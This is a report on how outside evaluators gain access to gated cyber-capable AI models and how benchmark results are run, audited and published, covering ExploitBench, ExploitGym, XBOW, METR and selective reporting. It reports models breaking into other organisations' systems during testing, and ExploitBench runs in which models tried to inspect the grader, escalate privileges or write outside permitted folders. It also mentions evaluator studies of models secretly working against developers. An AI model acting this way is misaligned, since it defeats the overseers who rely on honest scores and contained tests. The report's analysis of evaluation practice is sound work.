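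The most expensive run on DeepsecBench cost $128, so $1,000 would pay for seven such runs. But the money covers models that anyone can already pay to test. Participants must also follow the ordinary usage policies, and researchers can lose their accounts if their security prompts break the rules too often. Anthropic can make exceptions for people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, but that does little for evaluators without such a connection.

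OpenAI once ran a programme much closer to what benchmark builders need. In December 2024 it invited safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested building new evaluations as one use of that access. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

### Verification programmes

For most evaluators, the best route to Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Its rules don't mention benchmarking. By default, Anthropic allows members "internal use", meaning security work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. Security work for customers is "external use" and needs separate approval.

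Testing on a public benchmark doesn't clearly belong to either category. RealVuln's 26 applications aren't the evaluator's own products, but scanning copies of them on the evaluator's own computer endangers nobody and closely resembles independent bug research. Testing tools for a paying client is closer to external use, and Anthropic can remove members who serve customers without approval. A company whose only business is ranking AI models might also have trouble meeting the condition that an applicant's main business be defence.

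Evaluators are safest describing the benchmark, including their plan to publish scores, in the application. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to one successful applicant, Anthropic relaxed its safeguards only for the uses the applicant had described, and reserved the right to withdraw the change if the account's activity went beyond them. The email predates the current tiers, but an applicant who wrote "penetration testing" and then published a ranking of models would still struggle to argue that the approval covered it.

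At least one member has published test results. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is a log of six evaluation runs by Sunglasses, a security vendor that Anthropic approved in April. The runs covered four public Claude models because the programme didn't yet include Mythos. The log is the vendor's own, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would welcome a ranking that put Mythos behind a competitor.

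The tier an evaluator needs depends on the test. Defense Access is probably enough for RealVuln or DeepsecBench, but ExploitBench would need Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. An individual's approval for Defense Access covers only that person, so two volunteers who run a benchmark together would each need approval or have to apply as an organisation.

Academic groups may struggle to get Red Team Access. A university counts as an organisation, but Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from four types of applicant: in-house red teams (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses), established security firms, smaller testing firms and government red teams. A university group that builds exploit benchmarks isn't clearly any of these. It would also have to confirm that it runs background checks and controls its outbound network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide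 within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews.

Some of the security rules affect the harness. Many programs connect to a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it prompts, and log in with a long-lived key. Defense Access stops allowing these keys on 15 December 2026, so a maintainer whose harness uses one will have to change how it logs in. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. An evaluator should log those blocks separately from wrong answers.

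Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so a test in which the model reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $120.

OpenAI's rules also don't mention benchmarks. As of June, OpenAI allowed approved users to work on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A copy of an open-source application on the evaluator's own machine should qualify. Approved users can't share their access, so an evaluator couldn't set up a public website where visitors run their own tasks on the model. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to the specialised cyber models.

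OpenAI requires applicants to supply identification and explain their professional use, according to the form on its *Request Daybreak Access* page. It also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and the maintainer of a good public benchmark can make that case. Because OpenAI approves each user individually, it can't avoid some choosing between applicants, though its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" when the company opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to its first vetted users in April (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

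### Testing a product, or borrowing someone's access

An evaluator can also test a product that contains the model. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic has planned to make Mythos available in other companies' security tools. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* gives examples such as incident response platforms and threat detection tools for hospitals and utilities. The evaluator needs a subscription to the product, but not approval for the model itself. To use Claude Security, the evaluator must be a Claude Enterprise customer.

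A subscriber could scan RealVuln's applications with Claude Security and score the findings, much as Semgrep used the product in its August comparison. For a company deciding whether to buy Claude Security, this would be more useful than a test of the model alone.

Scanning code with Claude Security is a poor way to measure how good Mythos is. The evaluator can't prompt the model, give it more time, or test its exploit writing. The underlying model can also change. Claude Security moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within about three months, so a score reported without the scan date could belong to either.

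These limits follow from Anthropic's rules for companies that build on its restricted models. Anthropic accepts applications for "constrained" products, whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, which are the ones an evaluator would want. Companies can register their interest through Anthropic's form *Build on Claude Mythos 5*.

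Stenberg had someone with access run his curl scan for him. A benchmark maintainer could do the same with a Glasswing partner, if the partner is allowed to report the result. Anthropic at first strictly limited what partners could share. On 18 May it began to let them share information about cyber threats with others who might be exposed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). That change concerned threats, not performance figures, so a partner would be wise to ask Anthropic before publishing a score.

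### XBOW's invitation

XBOW sells AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's live systems. Its test of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a vendor inviting an evaluator to try a gated model. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked XBOW for help about two months before the company published its results on 12 May. The invitation must have come around mid-March, some weeks before the public launch.

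Ziegler wrote for XBOW that the company could "finally share" its findings, which suggests it had been waiting for permission. By then, regulators and investors had been reacting to Anthropic's claims for five weeks.

Ten XBOW experts used the model both through its API, to power XBOW's own agents, and inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Ziegler reported the two uses separately.

The main benchmark consists of open-source web applications, frozen at versions with known flaws. A model passes a case only if, within 80 actions such as running a script, it finds a flaw and proves that the flaw can be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the application's source code.

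The same percentage cut in misses can add many discoveries or few, depending on how many flaws the older model found. If Opus 4.6 had found 50 flaws out of 100, a 42% cut would reduce its misses from 50 to 29, and Mythos would find 71. If Opus had found 90, the same cut would reduce its misses from 10 to about 6, and Mythos would find about 94. Ziegler also recommended looking at the odds of discovery, the number of hits divided by the number of misses. Odds make differences near the top look larger. A model that improves from 90% to 95% finds 5 more flaws per 100, but its odds more than double, from 9 to 19.

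XBOW also found weaknesses in Mythos Preview. When asked to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5, although XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku. Mythos tended to apply rules more literally than Opus, which followed their intent. Anthropic had said that Mythos would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and when XBOW adjusted for estimated running costs, Mythos was no longer the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks.

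SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* called this "independent benchmarking". XBOW chose the tasks and ran the test itself, so the result is better evidence than a score from Anthropic. But outsiders can't repeat the test because the benchmark is internal to XBOW, which makes mistakes in the coverage harder to resolve. For example, SecurityWeek reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos on a fixed token budget, whereas Ziegler had written that Mythos was the most precise model token for token and lost its lead when XBOW compared costs.

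XBOW also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its agents run on models like Mythos, so it benefits if the models are powerful, but not so powerful that customers no longer need XBOW. Ziegler concludes that Mythos is brilliant at reading code but needs a system like XBOW's to test live sites, which suits the company. The evidence is that removing the live site hurt performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the set was visible in the code. This finding may well be true, but it is the one that most needs to be repeated by someone who doesn't sell live-site testing.

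Evaluators can't apply for an invitation like this one. It probably helped that XBOW already had a benchmark it ran on every new model, so a maintainer who wants an invitation might start by publishing careful tests of public models. In June, Anthropic said it would prioritise "safety testers", among other groups, as it expanded Glasswing, but someone who tests bug-finding ability may not count as one.

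Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also invited outside organisations to test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. For GPT-5, the outside tests included offensive cybersecurity.

Past assessments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much evaluators depend on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its past assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the companies. The assessments marked "no company involvement" cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

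Vendors can also halt invited testing. During the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into other organisations' systems while being tested. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. When it resumed them, it added checks that the test environment was isolated and monitoring that could stop a run before the model took an unauthorised action. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it left evaluators without access.

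*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes making these private invitations routine. AI companies would give an outside auditor API access to a near-final checkpoint at least a week before release, and the auditor would publish the results on launch day. If a company wanted its model tested in its own harness, the auditor would also test it in a standard one and report both scores. For Mythos Preview, outside results would have been published alongside Anthropic's claims on 7 April. However, one week is short, and the auditor would need some way to confirm that the checkpoint matched the released model.

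### Government institutes

Government testers can get versions of a model that customers cannot buy. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported testing the two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. Both took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

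The institute had also tested Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. Because the institute tests models from competing companies, its results can help buyers compare them. Ziegler, for example, cites an analysis of the institute's figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, according to which the real choice was between paying for a short run of Mythos and letting GPT-5.5 work for as long as necessary.

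The Zero Energy result still measures danger more than usefulness. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A bank can reasonably conclude from the result that attackers with such a model would be a serious threat, but it can't work out how many flaws GPT-6.2 Astra would find in the bank's own code or how many false alarms its staff would have to read.

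In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that the center, like METR and the British-founded evaluator Apollo Research, lacks the time and model access to test rigorously. The US government also has a secret framework for deciding which frontier models can be released. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the framework has been only "very partly" revealed.

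Jake Taylor, who set up the US center and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants the opposite approach. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public benchmarks that people can interpret. A government institute would be well placed to run such a benchmark for gated models because it can keep a model secure and doesn't sell a scanner. NIST, where the center is based, could add a security test to its public leaderboard.

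### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside the company get the deepest access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require certain redactions.

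Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders who see the evidence can tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

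| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

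Apollo's team of six will stay for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Depending on the project, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to the staff responsible.

This is far more than a customer gets, but less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

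More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already set out what they thought such arrangements should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
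- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.
- Companies shouldn't be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them or causing them to lose their funding.
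- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

OpenAI's pilot does well on the second condition but falls short on the fifth, since OpenAI limits each assessor to what it needs for an agreed project. Goodfire's role also raises a question about independence, as Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings. Mowshowitz also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had said no, which is at least some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

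Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

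### Why deep access doesn't produce a ranking

A buyer cannot learn from any of this whether Mythos 5.2 finds more flaws than GPT-6 Cyber. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes the problem well. Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but what the public can learn depends on which questions the evaluator asks and whether anyone else can check the answers.

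OpenAI's four assessors are studying how its models behave and how well the company supervises them. If Apollo found no sign of models working against OpenAI, and METR reached an equally reassuring conclusion at Anthropic, both reports would be valuable. But they would rest on different tests of different systems, and neither would contain a precision or recall figure.

The closest thing to a comparison across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But METR assessed the risk that AI agents would act against the companies using them, not how useful the models were.

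Standard measurements are harder to design for loss of control than for finding bugs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early, since AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could prove or disprove. They could easily make such claims about code security. For example, a company could claim that its model finds 60% of the flaws in DeepsecBench, and an evaluator with access could check this in a few days. So the vendors have given outsiders much less access for testing code security, where results would be simple to compare, than for studying loss of control, where they are hardest to compare.

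They have a good reason to put safety first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the argument is sound, and a public benchmark can't replace an evaluator who can examine the training process.

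Embedding also does not replace broader access for independent researchers, and evaluators themselves seem to accept this. The Forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to such access, and its signatories include the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that publish benchmark results. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

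The two could be combined with little extra work. METR's staff at Anthropic already have equipment, security clearance from the company and access to its internal tools. If Anthropic agreed, they could also run Mythos 5.2 on a public security benchmark without the model leaving the company. The benchmark's owner would have to trust METR with any secret questions, and METR might not consider this a good use of its time. But this arrangement would answer the objection that volunteers can't keep a dangerous model safe.

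### What the law requires

The law gives evaluators little help in getting access. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means. A company could argue that a week with the public version is enough, while an evaluator might need a month with the safeguards off. The paper found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

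California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to involve any, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would go further. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), experts outside the AI companies would judge whether each company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The commentary predicted that the bill would create a market for independent verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Such a market might produce more organisations capable of testing a gated model safely. But the bill, like the European code and the Californian law, is about catastrophic risk, and a company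 could comply with all three without letting anyone compare its model's bug-finding with a competitor's.

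## Who runs the test and who decides what is published

After a vendor agrees to a test of its gated model, the vendor and evaluator still have to settle who will run the test and who will decide whether to publish the score. The vendor might run the test and leave publication to the evaluator, or give the evaluator access to the model but keep the right to edit the report. The table lists four common arrangements, from least to most independent.

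| Arrangement | What the evaluator can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs the test and reports the score | Very little, unless the vendor publishes its data | Scoring mistakes, a flattering set-up, bad runs left out |
| The vendor runs the test and hands over transcripts | Scoring mistakes and cheating by the model | The vendor may hold back some runs or use a different model |
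| The evaluator runs the test on lent access | Also bad runs and odd settings | The vendor may change the model behind the access or block the result |
| The evaluator runs the test and publishes without the vendor's consent | Also attempts to block the result | The evaluator's own mistakes and bias |

A model can cheat by getting credit without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer on the test machine. A good grader prevents most of this, and evaluators can often catch the rest by reading the transcript, which records what the model wrote and did during a run. A vendor can also cheat by running a test ten times and handing over only the three best runs, which evaluators could not detect from those three transcripts.

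Vendors usually run their own tests for system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company had released. It cites an internal set of tests on which they matched or beat Mythos 5, but outsiders can't verify these claims.

Evaluators normally publish results on public models without the vendor's consent, but this is much harder with a gated model. Even an evaluator with a written right to publish will probably want the vendor's goodwill when the next version comes out.

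### How ExploitBench checks a result

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests how well models write exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, shows how much an evaluator can verify when the vendor runs the model. The test uses 41 flaws that V8's developers had already patched. The model gets the patch, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find a new flaw. Lee and Brumley set a limit of 300 turns because a time limit would penalise models on slow servers and a cost limit would penalise expensive ones.

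The benchmark groups its 16 automatic checks into five stages. Each model had three trials per flaw, and the table counts a flaw at a given stage if at least one trial reached that stage.

| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
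| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier that stops a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the program's memory. Most of the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models appears at this barrier.

The grader is hard to fool. Models can experiment on their own copy of V8, but the grader runs each submission on untouched copies. For the more advanced stages, it repeats the check three times, with new random secrets and a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the submission works every time. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, none of which earned credit. They also found 19 attempts to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges and two to write outside the permitted folder, all of which failed.

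These checks also protect against a vendor that exaggerates. If Anthropic had falsely reported a success, the submitted exploit would have failed when Lee and Brumley ran it through their own grader.

### Anthropic's part in ExploitBench

The published accounts disagree about who ran Mythos Preview. The preprint states that Anthropic supplied credits but "had no involvement in the measurements themselves". Lee and Brumley write on their website that they had no access to Mythos, and that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on its own infrastructure with their harness and grader. Lee and Brumley then audited, reproduced and manually verified the runs. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, also say that the company ran the models, so the preprint is almost certainly wrong on this point. Someone who read only the preprint would think the evaluators had run Mythos themselves.

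Lee and Brumley ran the other companies' models themselves, so the comparison between Mythos and GPT-5.5 is between a vendor-run result and an evaluator-run one. This difference can matter even if everyone is honest. In the version of the test that sends models automatic reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro's connection failed about three times as often as in the basic version, and the model reached the relevant code for only 29 flaws, down from 40. A vendor using its own servers may be less likely to lose runs this way, but connection trouble is very unlikely to explain a gap of 18 to 0.

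Anthropic ran five trials per flaw, compared with three for the other models. Lee and Brumley counted the first three and kept the other two as a check on reliability. This rule is sensible because it stops anyone from replacing a bad trial with a good one from the spare pair, but it wouldn't reveal a vendor that ran trial one twice and deleted the worse attempt. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. A harness could rule it out by registering each run on the evaluator's server before the model's first turn, so that an abandoned run would leave a gap in the record.

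The preprint's audit figures may leave out the Claude runs. With nine models, three trials and 41 flaws, the basic version of the test should have produced 1,107 runs, but the audit figures cover only 615, exactly the number that the five models from companies other than Anthropic would produce. Separate figures for the Claude runs would settle this.

Outsiders can't do the audit themselves, because Lee and Brumley published full transcripts only for public models. When Epoch AI compiled its index of cyber benchmarks in June, the downloadable data didn't include the April version of Mythos Preview, so Epoch copied the scores from the website. There is a reasonable case for withholding the transcripts. In one, Mythos used an unpublished approach that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. The website does show Mythos's average score on every flaw, which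 is enough to recalculate the ranking but not to see how the model earned its scores.

Other sites repeat these scores. Epoch AI, for instance, takes the numbers on its page about the benchmark from the public leaderboard. These copies all come from Anthropic's runs, so a reader who finds the same score on three websites might wrongly think three groups had confirmed it.

Anthropic also ran Opus 4.7, which is public, and the harness is open source. An evaluator with approval for security work could therefore test Anthropic's process by repeating those trials for roughly $3,600, the cost listed on the leaderboard. If the score came out about the same, there would be less reason to doubt the Mythos score.

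### Eighteen flaws or twenty-one

In the best-known result from ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. That total combines two versions of the test. The model succeeded on 18 flaws in the basic version and 16 in a version that reminds a stalled model to check its work or keep going. Thirteen flaws appear in both lists, so the total is 18 + 16 − 13 = 21. It therefore reflects six trials per flaw, compared with three for the basic version alone.

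Cheng and colleagues explain that they combined the two, but others repeated the number without the explanation. The Decoder reported that Mythos reached the highest tier on 21 flaws with "occasional human hints". The reminders are automatic, and Mythos succeeded on 16 flaws with them.

A company with ties to the benchmark made a bigger mistake. Bugcrowd, where David Brumley is also the chief AI and science officer, announced that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the flaws. On the leaderboard, the best version of GPT-5.5 did so for 10 of 41, about a quarter. Bugcrowd may have confused this with the previous stage, control inside the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 reached on 22 flaws when it had reminders. Anyone can find the error in a few minutes because the leaderboard is public.

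Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. It builds training environments that teach AI models to find and exploit flaws, and its customers include some of the leading AI labs. A benchmark that makes labs want higher exploit scores is good for that business. This doesn't favour Anthropic over OpenAI, as far as anyone can tell, and the automatic grader leaves little room for bias in individual scores. But readers should know about the interest, particularly as the announcement advertises the training environments alongside the benchmark.

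### ExploitGym

Vendors were more closely involved in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academic authors designed the test, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped to run some experiments. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Two *ExploitGym* co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also helped to write Anthropic's own report on the results.

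That sounds worse than it probably is. OpenAI and Google had people on the project too, and they would have had every reason to object to a test that favoured Claude. The results don't all favour Claude either:

| Successes within two hours | Tasks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 120 |

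With the usual defences switched off, Mythos won overall, but GPT-5.5 did nearly twice as well on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The models still succeeded sometimes, but much less often, when the defences were on.

ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers a known flaw. To succeed, the model has to turn that input into an attack that reads a secret it can't normally access. An AI judge examines the record to decide whether the model used the intended flaw or got the secret an easier way. Mythos obtained the secret 226 times, and the judge accepted 157 of them. Opus 4.6 obtained it 36 times, and the judge accepted 15.

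The judge therefore removed almost a third of Mythos's successes. An AI judge can make mistakes that ExploitBench's fixed checks avoid, so it would be worth having people review a sample of its decisions. The total of 157 better measures how well Mythos exploits a given flaw, but someone worried about attacks might care more about the 226, since a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

A time limit can favour whoever has the fastest servers, so it can matter who ran each model. The limit doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic here, because Mythos averaged fewer model calls per task (289) than GPT-5.5 (375).

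Opus 4.6, which Anthropic ran, succeeded 15 times and spent an average of 67 minutes on each task. The newer Opus 4.7, which isn't marked as an Anthropic run, succeeded seven times, averaged 14 minutes and apparently stopped early on many tasks. It may have been more likely to refuse to write exploits, or something in the set-up may have blocked it, so these scores don't show that Opus 4.7 was half as capable.

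### METR's terms for Mythos

METR ran its own tests of Mythos 5.1 but had less control over its report. Under an unpaid agreement, it assessed how much the model could help with AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave it ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

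Ten business days would be plenty for most security benchmarks. Lee and Brumley estimate that a full set of ExploitBench runs takes only a few hours if the tester can run enough of them in parallel.

METR based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. This reliance on Anthropic matters more than the deadline. Anthropic's system card then reported that METR's findings were consistent with the company's assessment, which would be strong evidence if METR had measured everything itself. Since METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own scores, some agreement was to be expected.

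METR had a practical reason to want tests beyond its own. For the June release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they weren't enough to establish the limits of what the model could do.

Anthropic's right to edit is the weakest part of these terms, because readers can't see what it changed. METR could refuse to sign a text it thought misleading, which is a safeguard. The same terms applied to Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, but they were published on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model.

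METR got better terms for a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That is frustrating for readers, but they at least know that something is missing, which they wouldn't know after an ordinary edit.

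A benchmark score is much easier to protect from a vendor's edits than a report of this kind. The evaluator can publish the score and the settings without revealing how the model works, so the vendor has little reason to ask for editing rights.

### Reporting the best of several tries

A vendor that decides which results to publish can raise its score without improving its model. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 55, 60 or 65 on a test, depending on luck. Its average score is 60. If the vendor enters the model twice and reports the better result, the chance of at least one 65 is 5 in 9, the chance that the better result is 60 is 3 in 9, and the chance of two 55s is 1 in 9. The expected score is:

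(5 × 65 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 55) ÷ 9 = 62.2

If a vendor enters the same model five times, its expected best score is 64.3, a gain of more than four points.

Trying several versions of a model and releasing the best one is ordinary product development, but the winner's score probably reflects luck as well as quality. Testing the winner again and publishing only the new score corrects for this. In the example, the expected new score is 60, however many entries came before it.

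ExploitBench also counts the best of three trials, but it does this for every model and discloses this. The result shows what a model can do given several chances, which is fair to measure. The average is more useful to a buyer who plans to run the model once.

### Chatbot Arena in 2025

Selective reporting caused a public argument in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Its operator, LMArena, let developers test unreleased models privately before choosing which one to launch.

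In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for its new model Llama 4 Maverick. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before Llama 4's release. To show how much luck affected ratings, they entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. They also found that a few large companies got far more of the site's voting data than anyone else, which they could use to tune their models to its users' tastes. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing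 scores after a test.

LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, that it had described this policy publicly, and that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. The lead author and several others worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised. Those ties don't affect the main point about luck, which follows from arithmetic.

It is harder to say how much harm private testing did. If a model's score starts too high by luck, votes cast after its release gradually correct it, as long as the site gives little weight to the votes from private testing. But the press reports the ranking in the first few days after release.

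Gated models make the problem worse. Once Llama 4 was public, LMArena could add the downloadable version and compare it with the one tested earlier. Nobody outside the vendor could do that with a model such as Mythos unless the vendor agreed. Anyone running a benchmark that accepts gated models should therefore publish how many versions each vendor tested, including the ones it never released.

### MLPerf's rules for products not yet on sale

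MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, has dealt with a similar problem for years. Chip makers run the tests themselves and often want to show results for products that customers can't yet buy. MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, sorts entries into three categories. Customers can already buy or rent "available" systems, and "preview" systems should go on sale soon. The third category is for research, development and internal systems, which may never be sold.

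A vendor that enters a system as a preview has to enter it again as an available product in a later round, normally within about six months, and it has to perform at least as well, allowing for small variations. Otherwise, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. A company therefore can't keep a score it earned with a special prototype if it then sells something slower.

MLPerf also has competitors check one another's results. Vendors submit their code and logs, and the other entrants can examine them and raise objections before the results are published. Engineers at rival chip makers are among the people best able to spot a trick in these submissions.

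A security benchmark could adopt most of this. Suppose a vendor enters a gated model in March and it scores 70. The leaderboard would label the score "restricted" and give a date by which the vendor must retest the version that approved customers receive. The original result would stand if that version scored 69, but if it scored 58, perhaps because of new safeguards, the benchmark would mark the March score invalid and show the 58. A vendor that never meant to offer the model to customers could still enter it under a separate heading, as with MLPerf's research systems.

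MLPerf's review by competitors would need to change for exploit tests, because the transcripts may contain working attacks that no vendor wants to give a rival. A neutral reviewer could read them instead, as Lee and Brumley did for Anthropic. The MLPerf rules also let vendors choose which tests to enter, so a vendor can skip the ones it expects to lose.

### Contracts that forbid publishing results

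A contract can stop an evaluator from publishing the results of even a well-run test. Software companies have used contracts this way since the 1980s. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle did badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. The company then added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied it. People still call these terms DeWitt clauses.

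A vendor can reasonably argue for such a clause because databases have hundreds of settings, and a tester who gets them wrong can make a good product look slow. But the clause also lets the vendor block accurate results, and the vendor will naturally approve results it likes more readily. Readers then see a biased sample, as they do when a vendor picks the best of five runs.

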